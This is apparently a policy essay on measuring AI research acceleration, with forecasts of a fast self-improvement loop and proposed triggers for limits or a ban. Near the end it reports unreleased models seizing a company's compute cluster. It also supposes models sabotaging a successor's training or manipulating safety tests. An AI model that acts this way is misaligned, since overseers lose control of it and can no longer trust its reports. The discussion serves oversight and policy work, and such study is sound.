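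A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold under the earlier trend. Doublings are therefore coming about 1.75 times as often, which is similar to METR's result for Anthropic. But the two measurements are not independent confirmation of the same thing, because both rely mainly on tasks with clear answers, and longer time horizons could come from larger training runs or better training methods as well as from AI doing research. The similarity supports the claim that models are improving faster but does little to explain why.

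The measure is also hard to keep up to date. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. By early 2026 the best models had nearly saturated an expanded set, and METR needed still longer tasks to tell them apart. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it managed tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the set could measure. Longer tasks take more time and money to prepare, since skilled people have to do them first to show how long they take. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure.

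Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits different curves to measures of AI capability to see whether progress has sped up. One is a straight line, while others bend upwards or give reasoning models a separate trend from earlier models. The separate trend tests for the kind of change nostalgebraist describes, in which a new training method causes a one-time increase in the rate of progress.

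If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should also come more often. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate. Counting discoveries measures progress more directly than counting agent workdays, though discoveries vary greatly in importance, and a field can produce more of them just because more people are looking. METR has also classified human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can check these public records, but they leave out the algorithms that AI companies keep secret, which matter most for how fast AI improves itself.

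## Can these measurements tell a fast loop from gradual progress?

An acceleration factor of two is compatible with both gradual progress and a fast loop. If progress is gradual, the factor could reflect a one-time gain from a good new tool, after which AI improves at a higher but steady pace. In a fast loop, it could be the first in a series of increases. The rate of progress would keep rising even if computing power grew no faster than before, because each better model would contribute more to the next one.

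### What happens after a doubling

A one-off gain in research productivity speeds up progress only temporarily, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. As a simplified example, suppose software efficiency and research effort each normally triple every year, the rough figures Cunningham and colleagues used, and AI then doubles the productivity of research effort overnight. In the growth model, software at first improves twice as fast as normal, and the later pace depends on how quickly AI's contribution grows.

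| AI's contribution after the first doubling | Pace after six months | Pace after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1.4 times normal | 1.2 times normal |
| Triples every year | 2 times | 2 times |
| Grows tenfold every year | 2.8 times | 3 times |

Even if the pace only stayed doubled, that would therefore suggest that AI is contributing more and more to research. METR's estimate can't yet distinguish these cases because it fits a single slope to models released over about a year.

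The comparison also has to account for growth in computing power. Kwa, in a METR note from July 2026, says computing power is tripling every year. That alone raises research input about 1.6-fold a year by the formula Tadepalli uses. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a factor of two.

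### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

Cotra infers the labour uplift from the doubled pace. If *F* is the acceleration factor and *s* is software's share of normal progress (between half and two thirds), software must improve 1 + (*F* − 1)/*s* times as fast, because chip progress has not sped up. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour uplift is the square of that number. For a doubling, Cotra estimates an uplift of 4 to 9, or perhaps 10 now that researchers have used up some of the easier ideas.

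An uplift of ten is much more than the gain from a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares the uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much no matter how many people it hired.

Squaring makes the required uplift very sensitive to the starting acceleration factor. Assuming AI is responsible for all of the acceleration, and without allowing for ideas getting harder to find, the required uplift is 2 to 3 at a factor of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and 16 to 25 at a factor of 3, the high end.

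The square also relies on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, being exactly 1. In the next table, σ varies, while labour and experiments are still equally important at the start and computing power follows its normal path.

| σ | Labour uplift needed for software to improve twice as fast | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
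| 0.8 | 5 | 14 | 4,100 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 36 |

At today's pace, a σ of 0.8 looks almost the same as a σ of 1. The difference would become obvious only later, since going ten times as fast would take a hundredfold uplift if σ is 1 but a several-thousandfold uplift if σ is 0.8.

Kwa estimates labour uplift from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to. If researchers spent half their time on code before AI, the uplift is 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code and that a line of code is worth as much as before.

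The estimated uplift is between 2.7 and 2.9 whether or not code can easily substitute for other research work. If substitution is difficult, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so to produce eight times as much code they must be writing it at least 23 times as fast. If substitution is easy, they will have moved time towards coding, and an hourly speed-up of about five is enough. Code and other work cannot be strict complements, because researchers who needed a fixed amount of other work for each piece of code could at most have doubled their output of code.

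The share of time spent coding matters much more. At 30% instead of 50%, the uplift falls to 1.9, and at 70% it rises to 4.3. AI may also write longer code for the same result. In METR's trial with early-2025 models, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 after correcting for the middle of that range and assuming AI helps less with the most important code. Some of the extra code may be barely useful, such as a diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have drawn by hand. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Kwa's note describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

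The two calculations disagree. Under Cotra's formula, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes software improve about 1.7 times as fast and raises the overall pace by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5, which is within METR's range but well below two. The code figures are from the spring, and the uplift may have grown a great deal by October. Alternatively, AI may help substantially with work other than coding. If neither is true, something besides AI labour caused much of the acceleration.

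### Cotra's extrapolation and the replies to it

Better models should speed up researchers further, who should then produce the next models sooner. If this acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, objects that this runs two questions together. One is how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and the other is whether progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support an earlier date for automation, but support an intelligence explosion only moderately. To judge the second question, he divides the loop into three links:

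- **From capability to labour.** A moderate rise in capability scores brought a large rise in useful research labour, so this link is much stronger than he had thought.
- **From labour to total research effort.** More labour roughly doubled the pace before any shortage of computing power stopped it. That rules out the strictest bottleneck views but not a bottleneck that appears later, which he always found more plausible.
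- **From research effort to capability.** Some of the recent speed-up came from progress simply getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, so this link is a little stronger than he had thought.

Davidson concludes that whether an explosion happens "still could go either way". He adds that even without continued acceleration, automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, and that society could not handle that pace either.

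His reasoning about the middle link assumes that labour caused the doubling, but Tadepalli attributes more than half of the acceleration to other causes, including extra computing power for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, even the strict bottleneck view (the 0.5 row in the table above) could still be correct. METR saw no clear bottlenecks ahead, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

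The capability scores are also consistent with a slower trend than the one Cotra extrapolates. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If a jump explains part of the rise, the later slope is less steep than METR's figure of 1.9.

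### Observations that would separate the two views

Five observations would do more than another estimate of today's pace, because the two camps predict different results.

| Observation | If a fast loop is starting | If progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration factor | Keeps rising | Levels off or falls back |
| Progress on a fixed stock of chips | Continues or speeds up | Slows as experiments run short |
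| Generation time | Shrinks, with gains per generation as large as before | Stays about the same, or shrinks because each step is smaller |
| Returns to extra experiments | Modest, because AI learns enough from small tests | Large, because experiments are what researchers lack |
| Tasks people still do | Disappear, including the choice of research directions | Remain, or give way to new tasks that AI cannot do |

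In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics that could supply much of this evidence. They wrote the paper because the existing data came mainly from capability benchmarks, which mostly test software engineering and show little about what happens inside a company. None of the metrics is reliable alone, so the paper recommends reading them together.

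Their metric for progress itself is compute efficiency, which is how much less computing power developers need each year to reach a fixed score. If the same score takes half as much computing power as it did a year earlier, efficiency has doubled. Measuring it every few months would show whether the pace was still rising. Companies could calculate it from existing data, though some might also need to run new evaluations or train new models. But it doesn't settle the second row of the table, because efficiency gains made while a company is adding chips might not continue once it stops adding them.

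Combining data from several companies can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate rises. An industry-wide index of research progress could accelerate for the same reason, so the acceleration factor is best measured separately for each company.

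Generation time is easy to miscount. Some of the unreleased models on METR's graph share dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks these are versions of the same pretrained model, separated by about three weeks' worth of progress. Counting every version as a generation would make the loop look very short already. The useful interval runs from the day researchers start using a model to the day they start using a successor it helped build, and only the company knows both dates.

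To measure the returns to experiments, Chan and colleagues suggest two figures that companies could compile fairly easily: how they divide their computing power among activities, and what share of research spending goes to computing power instead of people. The spending share will probably rise whichever camp is right, because chips are useful both for running AI researchers and for testing ideas. The division of computing power is more informative. A company that keeps moving chips from experiments to AI researchers presumably finds extra thinking more valuable than extra experiments, while one that leaves AI researchers idle to free chips for experiments has run into the bottleneck.

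Measures of the work left to people include how researchers spend their time, which software could track automatically, and how many researchers a company employs. Headcount is a slow signal, because a company might stop relying on its researchers well before it stops hiring them. Time records are more informative, because a fixed set of tasks that AI cannot speed up limits labour uplift. If those tasks took a tenth of researchers' time before AI, the uplift cannot exceed a factor of ten. The average uplift of about twelve in Anthropic's staff polls would therefore mean that such tasks had made up at most about 8% of the old workload. An independent record of how researchers now spend their time would be a good check on that claim.

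### Why new data may not settle the dispute

A group of experts who discussed such indicators in July 2025 doubted that they would resolve the disagreement in advance. They met at a closed workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four pictures of automation that the participants had in mind:

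- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, and its boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and more. Obstacles fall quickly because progress is so fast.
- **Fizzle.** AI also takes over more and more of the research, but each round of work yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some activities while others, such as inventing whole research programmes, stay at the human pace and limit the total. (The name comes from a rule about computer performance.)
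- **Expanding pie.** AI keeps taking over tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution. Research may go very fast with people still at its centre.

All four can begin with AI taking over coding and researchers reporting large gains. Each camp can also explain away results it did not expect. In 2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while others blamed poor software tools and expected rapid improvement once developers fixed them. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect a fast loop see it speeding up, while sceptics reply that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check. If no bottleneck has appeared, there may be none, or progress may not have reached it yet.

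A lack of benchmarks also makes it harder to tell a fast loop from gradual progress. Toner and colleagues divide research work into four levels, from engineering at the bottom through conducting experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, where the camps disagree most, and data about those levels may arrive only shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly AI advances through the lower levels, but a sceptic who thinks the upper ones are different in kind would learn little from that.

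The five observations still have some use despite their conclusion. If progress kept speeding up for a year while the number of chips stayed constant, someone who believes in an experiment bottleneck would find that very hard to explain. But a company has no commercial reason to run that test, and if the loop is fast, AI could advance a great deal during the year it takes.

### The forecasts that moved

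METR's assessment in November 2026 was a partial test of the CSET finding because it gave everyone the same new evidence. Many forecasters changed their minds, including some who had expected slow progress, but more about when automation will arrive than about what will follow it.

The AI Futures Project made the most detailed revision. It forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave even odds of this happening before 2029. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They reached this date in several ways, and also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would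 be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
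| Run the group's takeoff model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods in the table assume that automation produces no further speed-up. Progress at today's pace would be enough to meet their dates, so a person could accept the dates and still reject the idea of a fast loop. The methods are also not independent, because they rely on one company's figures and mostly on METR's interpretation of those figures.

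The February date is the earliest and the least secure. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Keeping only the runs that match therefore relies on a small and unusual part of the model's predictions. When they also required a milder 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the forecast date moved later. They looked for mistakes in the model that might explain the surprise but reached no firm conclusion.

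Their surprise also helps explain why the same evidence can change people's beliefs by very different amounts. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that this much acceleration had a 4% chance under a fast-loop view and a 1% chance under a gradual view. Someone who initially thought a fast loop was 20% likely, and who trusted METR's estimate completely, should now think it is 50% likely. If they thought METR had a one in ten chance of reporting such a figure even when the true one was much lower, they should move only to 24%. Both responses are reasonable, and because most of the evidence is redacted, outsiders have little to help them decide how far to trust the estimate.

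Paul Christiano, whose change of view is the most striking, made the gradualist case in 2018. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he predicted in November that progress would soon be very rapid, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. That would leave little time for the four-year doubling of world output that he once expected to come first. Earlier in the year, Patel had also expected superintelligence to take "at least the better part of a decade." In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030, citing AI's progress in fields with checkable answers and METR's findings.

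Mowshowitz changed his forecast less and thinks many people overreacted. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and asks why anyone needed METR's visit to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Some forecasters had updated earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author's probability of full automation by the end of 2028 had risen from about 15% to just under 30%, because AI had become so good at large programming tasks whose results are easy to check.

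*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, three weeks after METR's assessment. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, still far from the dates above. But he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%, and both thought the gap fairly small. Their predictions for 2027 are easier to tell apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

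## What evidence should move a policymaker from one regime to the other?

Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Erdil may not agree about takeoff speed until it is too late for a law to make much difference. A policymaker can still decide now which observations, called triggers, would change the rules, before anyone knows whom the result will favour. AI companies have already written triggers for AI research automation, and in November 2026 Anthropic said it had met one of its own.

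### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version of 8 July 2026, gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated AI research. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has four conditions:

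- Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, even greater acceleration would have to seem likely.

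Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold in a year.

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has revised it several times since. The July revision addressed the case where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays level because something else is slowing down. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

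Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. It plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, and public reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It recommends much more for the industry, such as showing that even a company's chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

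Since the February rewrite, the policy has required a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, which is unlikely in such a close race, or if all its rivals have strong safety measures that it lacks.

### Had Anthropic already crossed it?

Anthropic announced its changing view in the documents for its share offering. Zinner compared three versions of the same passage:

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
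|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models |

The last version does not give the date, the size of the expected acceleration or the models Anthropic has in mind. It also omits an earlier statement that no current model exceeded the threshold, although the company had said the day before that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 exceeded it.

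The distinction affects what Anthropic has to do, because some of the policy's duties, including mandatory outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. A determination about future models may not trigger these duties yet. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

On 6 November, between the second and third filings, Cotra argued from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR had said that even the mid-July models might have crossed it, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

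Cotra's summary omits the policy's first condition, which compares the present pace with the pace Anthropic would now expect without AI's help. METR's rough figures imply a ratio of only about 1.6. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the acceleration factor would have to reach about 2.7 to meet the condition. METR said a factor of 3 would not have surprised it, so Anthropic could have met the condition, especially since AI was already helping somewhat during the baseline period.

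The second condition is uncertain too. METR used average progress as its baseline, but the policy requires using the fastest sustained progress. If Anthropic's best earlier stretch was 20% faster than that average, a factor of 2 becomes about 1.7.

The condition about causes is easier to meet, because automation only has to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Even Tadepalli's estimate of less than half might qualify. However, Brinsa notes that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

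The public evidence therefore shows that Anthropic was close to its threshold in October, but does not establish that the company had crossed it. Anthropic could make its determination without settling whether it had crossed the threshold because it relied on expectations.

### Two thresholds from an international workshop

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* came out of a two-day workshop where 20 participants from universities, companies, governments and civil society agreed on two thresholds that do not depend on any one company's past rate of progress. By then, in early 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon also had safety policies that covered autonomous AI improvement.

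A laboratory reaches the first threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Losing half the staff halves the available labour at worst, so a labour uplift above 2 is enough to cross the threshold. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, based on Anthropic's code output, would put the company past it by the spring of 2026, but a commenter's guess of 1.55 for Mythos would not.

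By this point, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how their models are trained and tested, and have tools to catch AI agents that seriously misuse computing power.

The second threshold is closer to a fast loop. AI would cross it if it could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. It would have to do so within a year, for example, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run. By then, developers should tell their governments promptly about new dangers and have security that can withstand well-resourced attackers. The paper says AI may never cross this threshold, and it proposes no specific measurement because nobody can be confident whether a trend will continue.

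The participants called both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and warned that most of the safety practices would take more than two years to prepare. A legislator could use the first threshold to decide when to start inspections. The second describes the danger well but would be a poor legal trigger, because a direct test of whether AI can improve that fast would require letting it try.

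The paper also predicted that automation was unlikely to surprise developers. Anthropic's admission on 2 November is evidence against relying on that prediction.

### Late signals, self-assessment and secrecy

A trigger based on average progress goes off late if progress is accelerating. In the accelerating loop from the earlier sections, the true pace of software progress doubles after about ten months. The table shows when officials would notice the doubling if they compared average progress over a recent period with the initial pace.

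| Period averaged | Month in which the average reaches twice the starting pace | True pace by then | Months left until a ten-thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perfect measurement) | 10 | 2 times | 10 |
| 3 months | 12 | 2.3 times | 9 |
| 6 months | 13 | 2.7 times | 7 |
| 12 months | 15 | 3.8 times | 5 |

METR's estimate used models released over about a year. In this example, averaging over a year would leave five months to act, so a process that took six months to confirm the finding and halt the research would finish too late.

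Estimating the trend over a shorter period gives an earlier but less reliable warning. If new test scores arrive at a steady rate, halving the period makes the estimate nearly three times as uncertain.

Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" avoids the delay because a forecast is enough to meet the threshold. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see its basis, and METR could not publish the basis for Anthropic's. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

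Policymakers can also gain time by setting the trigger below the capability level that is dangerous. Anthropic's original policy had a sixfold buffer of effective compute, which the company dropped in 2024 because tests were too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. A sixfold buffer lasts about ten months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and five months at twice that pace. A law should therefore define its buffer in months and require the trigger to be recalculated as progress speeds up.

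Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the line. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outside reviewer can publish disagreements but cannot overrule them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so no official body makes these decisions instead.

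In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. Anthropic narrowed its definition on 8 July, a week before the date its August report covered. But it gave a substantive reason, and its November announcement counts against the prediction. That announcement had few consequences for the company, however, because its policy no longer has the "binary trigger" for stopping training that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described. If a legal ban depended on the same judgement, the company would have far more reason to delay making that judgement.

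A government should therefore assign the measurement to people with no stake in the result. They need access to raw training records and forecasts, including those that companies may reasonably keep from competitors. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer already receives a risk report with almost no redactions, so companies can share such material without publishing it.

The law should also restrain every leading company once any of them crosses a trigger. If it restrained only the company that reported the crossing, the most candid company would suffer first. The Institute for Progress similarly asks that early policies not put more cautious companies at a systematic disadvantage.

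Effective limits also hide the acceleration that a pace-based trigger is meant to detect. If a cap halves the speed of research while AI doubles it, the acceleration factor is 1 and progress looks normal. Under Anthropic's July revision, this would not count as crossing the threshold. Officials need an estimate of how fast progress would be without the cap. Otherwise, they may conclude from the cap's success that it is unnecessary.

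### What one observation can change

Suppose a policymaker thinks a fast self-improvement loop is 30% likely, then sees evidence that is three times as likely if a loop is starting as if progress is gradual. The odds of a loop rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or a probability of about 56%.

Whether this changes the choice depends on the thresholds from the earlier decision model, in which a ban has to be worth its cost.

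| Harm a working ban avoids, relative to the benefits a needless ban loses | Chance that a ban works | Ban if a fast loop is more likely than | Choice at 30% | Choice at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 50% | 9% | Ban | Ban |
| 20 times | 10% | 33% | Limits | Ban |
| 2 times | 50% | 50% | Limits | Ban |
| 20 times | 2% | 71% | Limits | Limits |

The observation changes the choice only in the middle two rows. In the first row, the policymaker should already have supported a ban. In the last, the observation would have to be nearly six times as likely in a fast loop as in a slow one to change the choice. The policymaker should therefore work out which row applies before commissioning another study of takeoff speed.

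The same change can come from evidence unrelated to speed. If a successful trial of inspections raised a ban's chance of working from 10% to 50%, the threshold would fall from 33% to 9%. A policymaker who still thought a fast loop only 30% likely would then favour a ban.

A third option is a conditional ban, enacted in advance and triggered by a detector. If the detector catches 90% of fast loops in time and the other figures are as in the first row, the conditional ban is better than an immediate one up to a probability of 47%. The observation raises the policymaker's probability above that threshold, so an immediate ban is now better than waiting for the detector.

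Each new observation counts in full only if it is independent of the others. Two independent observations, each three times as likely in a fast loop as otherwise, would raise the probability of a fast loop from 30% to 79%, and a third would raise it to 92%. But if all three come from one company's benchmark scores, they may carry little more information than the first. The forecasts that moved in November relied heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so a policymaker who counted each forecast as new evidence would become far too confident.

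### From graduated limits to a bright line

A policymaker should move from limits to a ban when evidence about speed shows that progress is compounding and that officials cannot keep up. The best sign would be a pace of progress that rises in two successive generations, after correcting for extra chips and for the limits themselves, because the effect of a one-off productivity gain would fade. If two such rises had a 60% chance of occurring in a fast loop and a 10% chance under gradual progress, seeing them would raise the policymaker's probability of a fast loop from 30% to 72%. These chances are invented, but the observation deserves more weight than another estimate that progress has doubled.

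The case for a ban over limits is stronger if the time between model generations gets shorter and each generation still brings as large a gain as before. Once a company can build two or three successors between inspections, inspectors are assessing models it has already replaced.

What counts as too fast a takeoff depends on the government. Suppose officials will tolerate at most a tenfold gain in software efficiency between the trigger and the halt. The table shows the highest acceleration factor at which they could set the trigger in the accelerating loop.

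| Months needed to confirm the finding and halt the research | Highest workable trigger |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 1.2 |
| 15 | None, because even the start of the loop is too late |

These factors are for software alone. By Cotra's reasoning, a doubling of overall progress corresponds to software improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is already beyond the workable trigger for a government that needs six months. A government planning to rely on a trigger should therefore shorten its own procedures first. For example, a legislature could settle in advance who may order a halt and how quickly a court must hear an appeal. This doesn't imply that governments should have banned the research in November, since nobody knows whether Anthropic's progress is following anything like this curve.

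Policymakers should give evidence that the limits are failing as much weight as evidence about takeoff speed. If reviewers keep missing harmful changes that inspectors plant in AI-written code, even after officials have cut the amount of AI-led research, further cuts may not help because people cannot judge the work. Repeated discoveries of unreported computing power would show that the cap was failing, but a ban would be even harder to enforce, so better verification should come first.

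Evidence that a model had deliberately altered the training or testing of its successor should also favour a ban, even if progress were slow, because graduated limits assume that people can detect sabotage in the work they let AI do. The Institute for Progress describes how unreleased OpenAI models took over one of the company's own computing clusters in July 2026. That incident is evidence about whether developers can control their models, and it would justify tighter limits on unsupervised research at any speed of progress. It is weaker evidence for a ban than tampering with a successor would be, since the models were apparently not trying to influence how the next one turned out.

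Before acting on any of this, a government needs reason to think that a ban would hold. In the earlier model, a ban that rivals were very likely to ignore became worse as a fast loop became more probable. In that case, a government with strong evidence of a loop should first urgently seek an international agreement, and impose the tightest limits it can enforce in the meantime.

### Evidence that should not decide the matter alone

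Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, but this is weak evidence about takeoff speed, because people who expect a fast loop and people who expect gradual progress both expect AI to write most of the code. If such a share were 95% likely on the first view and 85% likely on the second, observing it would raise a policymaker's belief in a fast loop from 30% to only 32%.

Staff surveys deserve little more weight. Anthropic's reported labour uplift rose from four to twelve, but part of that rise could come from the switch from a survey to emoji votes. Even if twelve were accurate, it would not show how much more research the company could do before it ran short of chips.

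After a jump on one benchmark or one company's index, officials should wait for the next models and check other measures. The Institute for Progress reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's own tests showed a new, steeper trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. A policymaker who had seen only one of these results would have been too confident about whether progress was speeding up.

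A company's announcement that it has crossed its own threshold also belongs in this group. It is a good reason to demand the underlying forecasts. But Anthropic's threshold doesn't measure exactly what a legislature would need to know, and another company could choose a threshold that is easier or harder to cross.

All these signals can justify less drastic measures, such as monthly measurements or inspectors inside the company. Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have milder consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed signals even for closer monitoring, but agreeing on signals for monitoring should be easier than agreeing on signals for a pause, because a false alarm would do little harm.

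### Returning from a ban to graduated limits

Three kinds of finding could justify lifting a ban. The first is that self-improvement is slow. If supervised trials on a fixed stock of chips repeatedly ran out of improvements, and the result held as the trials got larger, fast self-improvement would become much less likely. The second is that people can make self-improvement safe. For example, independent testers might plant hidden faults in models and confirm that developers reliably find them before training a successor. The third is that the ban has failed. If rival countries are clearly ignoring it, keeping it may only put the countries that obey further behind.

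The second kind is the most useful because policymakers can act on it without settling the dispute about speed. It reduces the harm that a fast loop would do, so a fast loop would have to be more likely for a ban to be worthwhile. A legislature could then return to a small cap and a long wait between generations, and loosen both gradually so that companies could not use all their accumulated chips at once.

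The decision model already accounts for the difference between a wrongly lifted ban, which could be disastrous, and a needless ban, which only delays benefits. In the case with a 9% threshold, the expected harm that a ban prevents in a fast loop is ten times the benefit that a needless ban loses, which is why the threshold is 9% and not 50%. Supporters of a ban often argue from the same difference that loosening should require stronger evidence than tightening. But a legislature that refused for this reason to lift the ban until the probability of a fast loop fell to 3% would be counting the same harm twice.

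A better reason to set a higher standard for lifting a ban is that lifting it may start a process nobody can stop, whereas keeping it for another six months preserves the choice. The simple model leaves out that difference because it covers only one decision.

The source of the evidence matters too. Suppose a fair test would give a reassuring result 80% of the time if progress is gradual and 20% of the time if a loop is fast. A policymaker who thought a fast loop was 56% likely would lower that to 24% after one reassuring result. If the company runs the test and can rework half of the alarming results until they look reassuring, the same result should lower the probability only to 46%. Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by luck. An unsafe company with a 10% chance of passing each quarter has a 57% chance of passing at least once in two years.

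AI may also produce much of the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of proof at this stage, because models might be able to manipulate the results. A government considering whether to let AI build its successors would need at least some tests designed and run by people, or by AI systems they had separate grounds to trust.

Tightening limits also needs safeguards, because a company might exaggerate a danger to restrain its rivals, and politicians might overreact to a frightening but minor incident. But officials can tighten a cap for three months on weak evidence and reverse the decision if they were wrong, whereas a ban with no end date needs stronger evidence.

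The main objection to a higher standard for loosening is that it could make a ban permanent. Suppose a legislature imposed a ban when the probability of a fast loop was 56% and would lift it only if that probability fell below 5%. Lifting the ban would require evidence about 24 times as likely under gradual progress as in a fast loop, or roughly three independent findings that were each three times as likely. If the ban forbade the experiments that could produce those findings, it would never end, even if the original fear was mistaken.

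A legislature can reduce this risk by licensing small, isolated experiments and stating beforehand which results would count as evidence for easing the ban. Officials should not be able to raise the standard after a company has met it. The law could also require a recorded vote every year on whether to keep the ban, which would stay in force if no vote was held. With an automatic expiry, the ban's supporters would instead have to win a vote to renew it, but companies could then plan to wait for it to lapse.

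These provisions only partly solve this problem. Small experiments may stall because they are small, and only a full-scale trial could show whether larger ones would stall too. If legislators consider that trial too dangerous to allow, only evidence of safety, not of takeoff speed, could justify lifting the ban.
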